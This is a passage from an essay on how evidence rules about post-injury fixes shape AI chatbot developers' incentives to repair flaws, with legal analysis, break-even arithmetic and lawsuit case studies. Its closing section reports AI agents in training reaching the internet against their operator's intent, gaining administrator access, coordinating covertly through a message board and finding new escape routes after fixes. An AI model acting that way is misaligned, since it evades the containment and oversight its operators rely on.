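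*Ault* was about a change to the product. Ten years later, in *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing Co.* (Bird, 1984), the same court held that a plaintiff suing under strict liability could also use a warning added after the accident. Duane Schelbauer, an ironworker, had slipped on an oily roofing panel and fallen 25 feet. The manufacturer, Butler, then added a warning to the information it gave dealers, and argued unsuccessfully that *Ault* did not apply because the panels themselves had not changed. So if a developer adds a notice telling users not to rely on its chatbot in a crisis, people harmed earlier can offer the notice as evidence that the product needed one.

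In 1991, the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* that strict liability for failure to warn requires a danger that the maker knew about or could have known about. This makes the claim look more like negligence, for which section 1151 does exclude evidence of later measures. A defendant could therefore argue that Mosk's reading of the section no longer fits warning claims. But *Schelbauer* binds the trial courts, so the argument would have to succeed on appeal. For now, a developer would do better to argue that a warning written in September is weak evidence of what anyone could have known in March.

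Section 1151 still bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove negligence. In *McIntyre v. Colonies-Pacific, LLC*, the owner of a shopping center hired an unarmed guard after an armed robbery at a jewelry store there, and McConnell (2014) upheld a decision to keep evidence of the hiring from the jury. But most plaintiffs suing over chatbots claim both negligence and strict liability. Edelson PC's complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) does so, and makes a separate failure-to-warn claim under each. A safeguard that OpenAI added after Doe's injury could therefore be allowed as evidence on the strict liability claims but not on the negligence claims.

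The judge would then have to instruct jurors to consider the safeguard for one claim and disregard it for the other. Posner doubted whether a court should admit evidence of a repair at all in a case with both theories, because it would affect the negligence claim so much. *Ault* included a negligence claim, and Mosk did not treat this as an obstacle. OpenAI's lawyers could still ask the judge to exclude the evidence as unduly prejudicial, but it would be odd for judges to do so routinely, since that would bar, in most cases, the evidence *Ault* allows.

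The plaintiff can also restore the protection by suing for negligence, because section 1151 applies to negligence claims. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported that a Los Angeles jury had found the two companies negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube when she was young. If a judge ruled that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, the strict liability claim would fail, since strict liability covers only products, and section 1151 would apply to the remaining claims. This evidentiary protection gives developers another reason to argue that a chatbot is a service.

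### Other states

In 1984, Bird named courts in seven other states that had accepted *Ault*'s reasoning: Illinois, Kansas, Nevada, New York, South Dakota, Wisconsin and Wyoming. The list is too old to rely on, because legislatures and courts may have changed their rules since.

Some states have adopted the federal approach in their own rules. The Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2006) covers product defects and warnings, and its drafters explained that protection no longer depends on the plaintiff's legal theory. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014) covers much the same issues.

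Massachusetts has a narrower rule. Its *Guide to Evidence Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026) uses the modern federal phrase "injury or harm" but excludes later measures only as proof of negligence or culpable conduct. This wording leaves room for the argument that succeeded in *Ault*.

Texas courts exclude evidence of the repair but not the manufacturer's written notice of a defect to purchasers. In *Kallio*, by contrast, Kelley treated both Ford's 1981 letter to owners and the new design as remedial measures. If a developer emails its business customers about a flaw in an older model, a Texas court could therefore admit the email as evidence even though a Minnesota court would exclude it.

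### State claims in federal court

Most claims for injury arise under state law, but a federal court can hear them if the parties are citizens of different states and enough money is at stake. In these "diversity" cases, the court follows federal procedure but must apply the state's substantive law, which determines who is liable for what. Flaminio argued that the repair rule was substantive because its main purpose is to encourage safety, and that the court should therefore use Wisconsin's version, which would have allowed the blueprints as evidence.

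Posner found the question difficult. He agreed that Rule 407 affects behavior outside the courtroom, but said it does so by controlling what jurors hear, on the theory that they overreact to repairs. He held that distrust of juries, a procedural reason, was enough to let Congress set the rule for federal courts. The Indiana Lawyer describes a later decision, *Fasanaro*, which also treated Rule 407 as procedural and applied the federal reading.

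The Tenth Circuit, which includes Colorado and New Mexico, took the opposite view in 1984 and applied state law. Courts there continued to do so even after the 1997 amendment to Rule 407. Elsewhere, a developer can generally expect federal courts to apply Rule 407, including when a federal court in California hears a California strict liability claim.

Two suits against OpenAI over the same murder-suicide may fall under different rules. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the estate of the man who killed his mother sued in federal court, while the executor of the mother's estate sued in state court in San Francisco. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case while the state litigation continued.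 If both estates rely on strict liability, only the mother's could use a safeguard OpenAI added later to prove that ChatGPT was defective.

Developers have limited power to choose between the two. A company sued in the courts of its home state generally cannot move the case to federal court merely because the plaintiff lives elsewhere. State courts normally apply their own rules of evidence, even when another state's law decides who is liable. A plaintiff from Minnesota who can sue a San Francisco developer in San Francisco may therefore benefit from *Ault*, so developers based in California have reason to plan around that rule.

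### Suits by attorneys general

State attorneys general are among those suing OpenAI. They often sue over deceptive or unfair business practices, or over a public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with the public's health or safety. They can ask for civil penalties, paid to the state, and for an injunction, a court order that tells the company what to do or stop doing. They may not have to prove a defect or negligence.

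The repair rule is awkward to apply to these claims. In a federal case against Meta, 29 states alleged that the company misled the public about how addictive its platforms were. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Meta argued that it could be liable only if its statements were false when it made them, while the states argued that in some places a misleading statement is enough.

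Suppose Meta later limited how long teenagers could use Instagram. If a state offered the limit as evidence that Meta had knowingly lied, it would arguably be using the limit to prove culpable conduct, which Rule 407 forbids. If the state needed to prove only that the earlier statement was misleading, whether or not Meta knew it, that purpose is not clearly among those Rule 407 prohibits. Meta could still object that a change made in 2024 is poor evidence about a statement made in 2018.

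A request for an injunction is different because the judge has to decide what the company should do from now on, which is hard without knowing how the product works now. Showing how it works now seems to be "another purpose" for which Rule 407 allows the evidence. A judge often decides such requests without a jury, in which case Posner's concern about jurors overreacting doesn't apply, although the concern about discouraging repairs remains.

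New Mexico's case against Meta was divided along these lines. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a jury first heard the claims about misleading statements. It found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge then heard the nuisance claim alone, using evidence from both phases, including testimony about sexualized conversations with Meta's chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* reported that the judge ordered a range of remedies as well as the fund.

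The jury counted violations by asking how many people under 18 in the state would not have used the platform if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. If violations are counted this way, a developer that delays a fix or a warning may add to its penalty with every new user.

In this kind of suit, the company itself may want to bring up its fixes. It can argue that an injunction is unnecessary because it has already solved the problem, or that it deserves a smaller penalty because it corrected itself. The repair rule doesn't obviously prevent this, since it bars evidence offered to prove fault or defect, and the company is trying to prove the opposite.

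Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026) reported that in the federal case the states, not Meta, asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to keep policy changes made after the suit was filed out of the jury phase. She denied the request as too broad but left the states free to make a narrower one. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) followed on August 26, nine days after the date set for opening statements. A consent judgment is a court order whose terms the parties have agreed on, so the court may never rule more fully on the point.

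If a developer facing both kinds of suit tells one court how much safer its chatbot has become, lawyers for injured users will read the transcript. Rule 407 would still restrict their use of the fix as evidence in federal court, but in a California strict liability case they could tell the jury about the fix and quote the company's own account of how well it works.

| Forum | Legal theory | Can a later fix prove defect? | Source |
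|---|---|---|---|
| California state court | Negligence | No; it cannot prove negligence either | FindLaw |
| California state court | Strict liability, design defect | Yes | Mosk |
| California state court | Strict liability, failure to warn | Yes; a later warning can show that one was needed | Bird |
| Federal court, outside the Tenth Circuit | Negligence or strict liability | Generally no | Counsel Stack; Posner |
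| Federal court in the Tenth Circuit | Strict liability under state law | Possibly, if the state's own rule allows it | Posner |
| Minnesota state court | Negligence or strict liability | No | Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes |
| North Dakota state court | Negligence or strict liability | No | North Dakota Courts |
| Massachusetts state court | Product defect | The text does not exclude it | Commonwealth of Massachusetts |
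| Texas state court | Negligence or strict liability | No, but a written notice of defect to purchasers can | Texas Rules of Evidence |
| Federal court, suit by attorneys general | Deception or unfair practices | Defect may not be an issue; use to prove deception is unsettled | Counsel Stack |

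## Comparing the legal cost of fixing with the cost of not fixing

A developer that knows which court it may face still has to decide whether a fix is worth its legal cost. If it fixes the flaw, people the flaw has already injured may tell a jury about the fix. If it doesn't, the flaw will injure more people, and they may tell a jury that the developer knew about it. The legal cost of fixing depends on how jurors react to news of a fix, which lawyers and judges have mostly guessed at.

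### How jurors react to a later fix

Chao (2019), in *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, put the question to more than 1,700 mock jurors. Chao, a law professor at the University of Denver, and a student, Kylie Santos, recruited the jurors online and paid them a few dollars each. Each juror watched a narrated trial of about 15 to 17 minutes, with arguments from both sides and instructions from a judge, and then decided whether the defendant was liable. Jurors who found the defendant liable also set the damages and decided how much to reduce them for the plaintiff's own carelessness (contributory negligence).

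The first case was a negligence suit against a landlord by a tenant who had fallen on the steep stairs of her building. It had five versions, each adding something to the one before. The basic version mentioned no repair. In the second, the landlord argued that a safer staircase had not been feasible. The third added evidence that the landlord had later put in a landing. In the fourth, the judge gave a simple limiting instruction. In the fifth, the judge also explained that the purpose of the instruction is to encourage people to fix problems.

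The landing helped the plaintiff win more often. The instruction that gave a reason reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The simple instruction seemed to reduce it slightly, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Damages did not change significantly in any version.

In the second case, a man hurt while snowboarding sued the manufacturer over the board's design. The manufacturer replied that it had made the board as safe as it could while still letting customers choose their own bindings. Other versions added a safer redesign, then the simple instruction, then the instruction with a reason. The redesign again helped the plaintiff win more often, and the effect was smaller than in the staircase case but still sizable and statistically significant. This time the simple instruction appeared to have no effect, and the effect of the longer one could have been chance.

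When jurors heard about the redesign, the manufacturer lost more often but paid less each time. Chao reports in *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* that the average award in the snowboard case fell from $310,000 to $259,000, while the share of fault jurors assigned to the plaintiff rose from 31 to 46 percent. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but their combined effect on what the plaintiff would actually collect narrowly was. Chao suspects that jurors thought better of a company that had improved its product. When the researchers multiplied the plaintiff's chance of winning by the average recovery, they found no significant difference between the versions of the case.

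The result on liability is fairly convincing, since the effect was in the same direction in both experiments. The result on damages is fragile, because it appeared in only one of the two cases. Chao, Robertson and Yokum nevertheless present it as a general finding in *The Case for Scientific Jury Experiments*, an article from a consulting firm that sells such experiments to trial lawyers. Both effects might also be weaker in a real trial, where jurors who have sat through weeks of testimony and read the company's emails have much more to consider than a new landing.

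Holland & Hart's *If It Ain't Broke, and You Fix It, Take Care*, a law firm's commentary on the study, advises that a defendant should consider telling the jury about a fix only when it will probably lose on liability anyway. It quotes the researchers' suspicion that damages fall only if the fix makes the defendant "look like a good citizen." Jurors might see a chatbot developer that added a safeguard a month after a death that way, or they might think it had waited for a lawsuit. They also probably would not blame a grieving family the way they seem to have blamed a snowboarder.

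Having a judge instead of a jury decide the case would probably not help much. Landsman and Rakos (1994), in *A preliminary inquiry into the effect of potentially biasing information*, gave a made-up product liability case to judges and laypeople. Some participants learned facts that the law did not allow them to consider, some learned the same facts but were told to disregard them, and a control group never saw them. The facts swayed the judges about as much as the laypeople.

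*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that very few injury suits go to trial. Even so, a fix raises the cost of settling. Carver points out that the plaintiff can hold out for more because a jury might misuse evidence of the fix.

### A manufacturer's arithmetic

Carver, a lawyer who defends manufacturers, used invented figures to show how the legal cost of fixing a product could stop a company from improving it. Each unit has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that costs $1,000, and the victim has a 50 percent chance of winning a suit. The company therefore expects to pay $50 per unit. A design change costing $10 a unit would lower the chance of an accident to 7 percent and the victim's chance of winning to 40 percent, so the company would expect to pay $38 per new unit, including the cost of the change.

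The change does not improve units already sold. Carver assumes that if jurors hear about it, the owner of an old unit will win 75 percent of the time instead of 50, which raises the expected cost of that unit to $75. A company with one old unit and one new one would then expect to pay $113 if it made the change and $100 if it did not. If courts excluded the evidence, the company would expect to pay only $88 after making the change. Where courts admit the evidence, each old unit adds $25 to the expected cost and each new unit saves $12, so the company needs to sell slightly more than two new units for every old one before the change saves money.

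The increase from 50 to 75 percent matters most in this calculation, and Carver did not measure it. Chao's experiments support an increase but do not establish its size.

Most chatbots are closer to another of Carver's examples, in which the company recalls and repairs units that customers already have. A gear box stays on the road after the factory switches to a better metal, but a developer that runs its model on its own computers can replace every copy at once. Only the people already injured are then left to use the fix as evidence. (A model that people have downloaded is more like the gear box, because old copies keep running.)

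In the recall example, 5,000 units are in use and 400 have already had accidents. If the evidence is admitted, the recall costs $474,800 and doing nothing costs $430,000, so the company does nothing. The recall would cost less than doing nothing if the number of past accidents were below a threshold of 229, calculated using the same number of accidents for both costs. Carver puts the threshold at 337, but that figure comes from comparing the cost of a recall after 337 accidents with the cost of doing nothing after 400.

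A bigger problem than this slip is that the calculation assumes people hurt after the company decided to do nothing are no more likely to win than people hurt before. People hurt afterward usually have a better case because they can prove that the company knew about the flaw. If their chance of winning also rose to 75 percent, an unimproved new unit would cost $75. In the example with one unit of each kind, doing nothing would then cost $125 and making the change $113, which reverses the result.

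### A break-even point for one fix

A simpler calculation, which includes what happens to a company that knew, needs six quantities:

- N is the number of people already injured.
- n is the number of future injuries the fix would prevent.
- D is the average award to a plaintiff who wins.
- x is the rise in a past claimant's chance of winning if jurors hear of the fix.
- p is the chance that a future victim wins, given that the developer knew of the flaw and did nothing.
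- C is the cost of the fix itself.

Making the fix adds NxD to what the developer can expect to pay past claimants, and it also costs C. It saves npD in claims by people who would otherwise have been hurt. Counting liability alone, the fix pays when

npD > NxD + C,

which is the same as n > Nx/p + C/(pD).

Suppose a chatbot has already injured 100 people, and news of a fix would raise each one's chance of winning in court by 10 percentage points. If future victims would win 40 percent of the time and the fix itself costs nothing, the developer breaks even when the fix prevents 25 future injuries. If juries are harsher on a developer that knew about the flaw, and future victims would win 60 percent of the time, the break-even point falls to about 17. The size of the awards makes no difference in this example because it is assumed to be the same for past and future victims.

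If the flaw injured those 100 people at a steady rate over a year, it will injure another 25 in three months. A developer that expects to keep the chatbot running longer than that saves money by fixing the flaw, even if every jury hears about the fix.

Not every jury will hear about the repair, so the value of x should allow for the chance that a judge excludes the evidence. The repair rule, Rule 407, does not guarantee exclusion, partly because a careless witness can make the evidence admissible. Harvard's *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a set of teaching notes on evidence law, describes a suit by a guest who was attacked in a motel room. The owners later installed safety chains and peepholes. At trial they testified that such devices only gave guests a false sense of security. An appeals court held that this testimony disputed the devices' feasibility, so the guest could tell the jury about the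 installation. An AI developer's witness could easily say the same about a self-harm filter.

But a judge may exclude the evidence even where the repair rule does not apply. The same notes mention a case about a walking cane. The appeals court's precedents allowed evidence of a recall in a strict liability claim, but the court still upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude it under Rule 403.

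If jurors would hear of the fix in three trials out of ten, x falls from 0.10 to 0.03 and the break-even point falls from 25 injuries to 7.5. With these figures, the repair rule changes the developer's decision only if the fix would prevent between 8 and 25 injuries. A fix that prevents more would save the developer money without the rule, and one that prevents fewer would not save money even with it. The range is wider when there are more past claimants, but a rule that matters only within a range cannot explain most decisions about whether to fix a flaw.

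### Adding the effect on damages

The formula assumes that a fix changes how often past claimants win but not how much they collect. But jurors in Chao's snowboard study awarded less after hearing about the redesign, and a fairly small reduction in awards is enough to change the answer.

To account for the change in the award, the calculation needs a past claimant's chance of winning without evidence of the redesign. If that chance is 40 percent, and the award is the $310,000 that jurors gave before hearing of the redesign, the claim is worth $124,000. If the evidence raises the chance of winning to 50 percent and lowers the award to $259,000, the claim is worth $129,500. The fix then costs the developer $5,500 per past claimant. The simpler formula, which keeps the award at $310,000, would put the cost at $31,000.

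With 100 past claimants, the total legal cost of fixing the flaw is $550,000. Each future victim's claim is worth $124,000, so preventing five injuries would more than offset that cost. This estimate leaves out the rise in contributory negligence, which would reduce the cost further and might turn it into a saving.

If jurors leave damages unchanged, as they did in the staircase case, the break-even point stays at 25 for the same rise in the chance of winning. A cautious developer should use the higher figure. A repair hurts the defendant because it makes jurors more willing to believe the old version was unsafe. The experiments don't support the idea that jurors punish a company for making a repair.

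### What it costs to know and do nothing

If a developer leaves a known flaw unfixed, future victims can use that inaction as evidence, and Rule 407 does not exclude it. Harvard's *The Exploding Pinto* illustrates this with the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a collision. If Ford knew of such accidents and did not change the tank, the plaintiff might use this to show gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, and to claim punitive damages. The notes suggest that this threat alone should make Ford act, in which case the repair rule is often unnecessary for large companies. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom likewise let the plaintiffs show that Tesla had notice and failed to act.

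Punitive damages can greatly change this comparison. If they triple what future victims collect, the break-even point in the first example drops from 25 to about 8. Past claimants can also seek punitive damages if the developer knew of the flaw when they were hurt. A fix cannot remove that possibility, though a prompt one may persuade jurors that the company needs less punishment.

The Pinto notes also include a hypothetical in which Ford offers evidence that it studied the accidents and deliberately kept the design, and that Chrysler put its fuel tanks in a similar place. An AI developer might similarly argue that it tested a filter, found that it cut off too many people who only wanted to talk about grief, and saw that no competitor used one. This may be a good answer to a negligence claim, but the developer would be conceding that it knew of the danger, which makes the defense risky if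 it was wrong about the filter.

The law may also require a seller to warn of risks after a product is on the market. Courts often follow the legal summaries published by the American Law Institute, a private body. Its Restatement (Third) of Torts says a seller is liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable person in its position would have warned. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people in danger and assume they are unaware of it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. It also depends on whether the risk justifies the burden of warning. Some states recognize the duty only in part or not at all.

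A truck maker may not know who owns a fifteen-year-old pickup, but a chatbot developer usually has an account for each user and can show a notice on the screen the same day. It would therefore struggle to argue that warning users was too much trouble. A developer whose model runs inside other companies' apps is less able to reach users, but it can at least tell those companies.

The duty to recall is much narrower. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or government order specifically requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. In California, however, the standard jury instructions allow jurors to find a company negligent if it learned of a danger after the sale and a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or refitted the product.

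These limits on recall probably help AI developers less than they help carmakers, because they protect companies that would have to get back products they no longer have. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers still has it, and a court could treat each day's conversations as something the developer chose to supply that day. There would then be nothing to recall, and the jury would decide whether the company was careless to keep offering the chatbot in its current form. A developer that has released a model for download can't get the copies back, so a warning may be the most a court could reasonably require.

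The rule about careless voluntary recalls gives developers a small reason to hesitate before recalling a model. A developer that announces it is withdrawing a dangerous model, then leaves it running for a few large customers, may be worse off than if it had announced nothing. It can avoid this by withdrawing the model for every customer.

### When fear of liability could hold back a fix

The table starts with 100 past injuries, a fix that costs nothing, a 10-percentage-point rise in past claimants' chance of winning, and a 40 percent chance of winning for future victims. It then changes one assumption at a time.

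| Change in the assumptions | Future injuries at which the fix breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Future victims win 60 percent of the time | about 17 |
| Jurors hear of the fix in three trials out of ten | 7.5 |
| Punitive damages triple what future victims collect | about 8 |
| Awards fall as in Chao's snowboard case | about 4 |
| All past victims sue but only half of future ones do | 50 |
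| The fix costs $20 million and the average award is $1 million | 75 |
| The chatbot has already injured 1,000 people | 250 |

Fear of liability most plausibly discourages a fix when there are many past claims and few injuries left to prevent. A developer might discover a flaw two weeks before it plans to retire a model. At 100 injuries a year, a fix would prevent about four more, well short of 25. The developer's lawyers could then rationally advise it to leave the flaw unfixed until the model is retired. But the next model often shares the flaw, especially if the developer trained it in a similar way, and injuries from that model count too. If the old model is about to be retired, the developer can also withdraw it early and truthfully say that it had already planned to retire it.

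Existing claims may also matter more because, as Posner argued in *Flaminio*, they are more certain than claims that might follow. Some people hurt later will never connect their injury with the chatbot. If only half of future victims sue, a fix has to prevent twice as many injuries to offset its legal cost. The difference may seem even larger inside a company, because the lawyer defending a current suit is accountable for its outcome, while perhaps nobody is accountable for injuries that have not happened yet.

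A company is more likely to delay a fix than to never make it. It could wait until it has settled its worst cases. This is a poor strategy if the flaw is still hurting people, because everyone injured in the meantime becomes another claimant with proof that the company knew about the flaw. Waiting makes more sense if the flaw rarely causes harm.

The comparison doesn't work for a company that can't pay what it owes. A small firm with $30 million that already expects to owe $40 million loses no more money when its chatbot injures another person. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that insolvency in effect limits liability, and that studies of environmental harm have found strong evidence that this limit affects how companies behave. For large firms, it matters only in a catastrophe. The limit also makes the fix cheaper for the firm, because the money spent on it would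 otherwise go to claimants. For a firm that is certain to fail, the legal cost of fixing and the cost of not fixing both fall to zero, so something other than liability will decide whether it makes the fix.

Nobody has shown how often companies reason in this way. In 1983 the Tenth Circuit found no evidence that manufacturers knew about Rule 407. Carver responded by collecting trade articles, handbooks for company lawyers and press reports, including a 1989 article in which a lawyer for the aircraft maker Piper discussed the frustrations of the law on later repairs. This is good evidence that some manufacturers knew and worried about the rule, but it doesn't show that any of them left a product unrepaired. According to Harvard's notes on the gear box case, neither side has data on whether the rule changes what mass producers do.

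### Commercial reasons to leave a model alone

For the $20 million fix in the table, the break-even point is 75 injuries, 50 of which are needed to offset the cost of the fix. If a developer facing that cost did nothing, an observer might blame the fear of lawsuits when the main obstacle was the cost of the fix.

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe ways to restrict a model that people already use, such as blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses and shutting the model down. They warn that developers may hold back because of reputational, financial and legal risks, and that a company that withdraws a model for safety may fall behind competitors that don't.

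Their main example shows how the commercial cost arises. A company raises the number of requests customers can make each hour, and new businesses start up that depend on the higher limit. Journalists then discover that people are using the model to run a campaign to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit for several months while it identifies the people responsible, exempting only customers such as emergency services. Every business built on the higher limit suffers in the meantime, including those that did nothing wrong.

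Some of those businesses might sue for breach of contract. This is also a fear of liability, and a developer could honestly cite "legal risk" as its reason for not restricting the model. But a legislator who responded by strengthening Rule 407, the repair rule, would not reduce that risk. O'Brien and colleagues instead recommend writing contracts that allow the developer to impose such restrictions.

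Competition can also discourage a developer from warning people about a danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) presents a mathematical model of two firms exposed to the same industry-wide accident. One can issue a warning, and the other may respond by taking precautions or by speeding up its own research. The model separates the first firm's potential losses in an accident from its potential losses to its competitor. Without a subsidy, the warnings firms choose to give make an accident less likely, presumably because a firm will accept the competitive loss only if the warning reduces its own risk. The same reasoning implies that a firm will withhold some useful warnings even if no court could hold it liable.

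The cost and timing of a fix can help distinguish fear of liability from a desire to protect revenue. A developer that fears a jury has reason to delay even a free filter, particularly if it faces many strict liability claims in California and courts would admit the fix as evidence under *Ault*. One that is protecting its revenue will release the free filter quickly but resist usage limits or a shutdown. A developer that adds filters within weeks of a death but keeps a profitable model on sale is therefore probably not worried about a jury.

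## Checking the prediction against what AI developers have done

If fear of liability often kept AI developers from fixing flaws, there would be signs of it. Developers would slow their work on a flaw after somebody sued over it. They would hold back fixes where the repair rule protects them least. For most developers that is California, where *Ault* lets a plaintiff offer a fix as proof of a defect. Or they would make fixes without announcing them, so that plaintiffs couldn't connect them with an injury.

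All of these traces are hard to look for. The fear starts when a developer learns that someone has been hurt, which may be months before a suit, so a slow response in those months counts as a trace too. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers normally gives everyone the same version, so it can't easily add a filter in Minnesota and withhold it in California. Developers also make many small changes that they would never announce, whether or not they feared being sued.

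Three cases have enough public dates to make it worth trying to check the prediction. The first is the Raines' suit against OpenAI. The second is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought against the company behind the Character.AI companion chatbots after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The third is California's suit over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack was carried out by AI agents, programs that do long tasks on a computer by themselves, which OpenAI was testing at the time.

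| | *Raine* | *Garcia* | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | April 11, 2025 | February 28, 2024 | July 11–13, 2026 |
| Notice to the developer | Software allegedly flagged 377 messages before the death; the suit at the latest | The suit at the latest | Early signs from late May; security alert on July 19 |
| Suit | August 26, 2025 | October 22, 2024 | November 16, 2026 |
| First fixes | Planned safeguards announced the day of the suit; parental controls on September 29 | Announced the day of the suit | Announced July 21, almost four months before the suit |
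| Later fixes | Retraining announced October 27, 2025 | Open-ended chat closed to minors in November 2025 | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring and a training pause by August 26 |
| Use in court papers | Plaintiffs attack the parental controls as ineffective | Settled in January 2026, before trial | State relies on OpenAI's own disclosures |

### The safeguards OpenAI added and the ones it had loosened

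On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in its post about safeguards it hoped to improve that they can become less reliable in long conversations. Adam Raine had been talking to ChatGPT for months. The repair rule probably doesn't cover OpenAI's statement, and the statement describes how Adam used the product, so a company worried mainly about a jury would hardly have chosen that day to make it.

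OpenAI released the parental controls less than five weeks after the suit, which was filed about four and a half months after Adam's death. The suit therefore seems to have sped up the fix. Trained reviewers and three kinds of alert are a lot to set up in five weeks, so OpenAI may have started work earlier. Either way, being sued did not lead the company to delay the release.

The months before the suit are harder to interpret. Employees wouldn't learn from an automatic flag on a message that a boy had died. If nobody at the company knew of the death until the complaint arrived, fear of being sued over it can't have caused the delay.

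In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its safeguards before Adam died, according to *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025). In July 2022 the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024 new guidelines required it not to "change or quit the conversation," but still barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Two months before the death, OpenAI issued a list of disallowed content that did not include self-harm.

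*News Alert* (2025), the plaintiffs' summary of the amended complaint, says that both changes removed safeguards and that OpenAI made them to keep users engaged. It reports that Adam's chats rose from a few dozen a day in January 2025 to 300 a day in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent.

These allegations are serious, but the February change is less clear-cut than the summary suggests. According to the summary, OpenAI weakened its ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to "take care in risky situations." But according to Ostrovsky, another part of the same guidelines still barred the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The figures on Adam's use also don't show that the change made him use the chatbot more, because a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have done so under any guidelines.

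The repair rule doesn't help OpenAI with this part of the case, because the rule covers safety improvements made after an injury, and the allegation is that OpenAI loosened a safeguard before a death. The family's lawyers say the allegation changes their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. They could make the argument without waiting for discovery because OpenAI posts dated versions of its guidelines online, and the plaintiffs' summary links to them. Relaxing safeguards seems to have put OpenAI in more legal danger than adding one did.

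The plaintiffs did use OpenAI's response to the suit against the company, but not quite in the way the repair rule anticipates. In their summary, they say OpenAI "was forced to admit" what it said about long conversations. They dismiss the parental controls as "immediately proven ineffective," arguing that the fix was too weak rather than that it showed the old product to be defective. They also object that the guidelines in force when Adam died had still not changed. That last objection would have been stronger against a developer that had done nothing.

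OpenAI's guidelines were unchanged six months after a death. OpenAI may have been withholding a fix, or it may have thought the guidelines were right. It is hard to say whether a chatbot should end a conversation with a suicidal person, because the person may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. On October 27, five days after the amended complaint, OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress.

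In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death, saying ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. The combined ChatGPT suits in San Francisco were still at an early stage in August 2026, and no judge appears to have decided whether jurors may hear about the parental controls.

### Character.AI and the year before the ban

Garcia sued in federal court in Florida nearly eight months after her son's death, and Character Technologies announced safety changes the day she filed. The changes included adjustments to the models that minors used, a clearer reminder that the chatbot is not a real person, and a notice after an hour of use. The company also said it had recently added a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for teenagers.

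The company took much longer to make the change that cost it the most. In October 2025, a year after the suit, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The ban took effect the next month.

Character Technologies released the inexpensive fixes, such as the disclaimer and the pop-up, immediately and delayed the one that would drive away teenage customers. This looks more like protecting revenue, because a company that mainly feared liability would have hesitated over the inexpensive fixes too. The company may also have thought the smaller changes would be enough until further complaints persuaded it otherwise.

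Contrary to the prediction, the slower fix also came in the case where the law offered more protection. Garcia sued in federal court in Florida, where Rule 407 covers strict liability claims, yet Character Technologies took a year to make its strongest fix. The Raines sued in a California court, where the protection is weaker, and OpenAI released parental controls within weeks. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and the fixes were not equally burdensome. Character Technologies is also based in California, so it could expect other families to sue it there.

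When the company announced the ban, it was already under pressure from a lawsuit, regulators and the press. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway had refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, including the product liability claims. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had demanded information about companion chatbots from Character Technologies, OpenAI and others. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators in its announcement. Garcia's case then settled, so the court never had to decide what a jury could hear about any of these changes.

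### The repair that came before the attack

The Hugging Face case is unusual because OpenAI has published a detailed account of a fix that failed. According to its technical report of August 26, 2026, agents in training started leaving notes for one another in May in Artifactory, a service the company ran so that agents could install software. By May 26, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time.

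On June 27 a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory, a JFrog product, as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the service and it went down. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator access. On July 5 and 6 OpenAI took the compromised system offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had exploited and told JFrog about the vulnerability. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The next day agents found another way onto the internet.

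OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not understand that the agents had been cooperating through the message board. They fixed the flaw the agents had used but left the agents still able to work together to find another. The report contains no sign that a lawyer advised anyone to wait. A company would probably leave such advice out of a public report, but poor communication between teams is enough to explain what happened.

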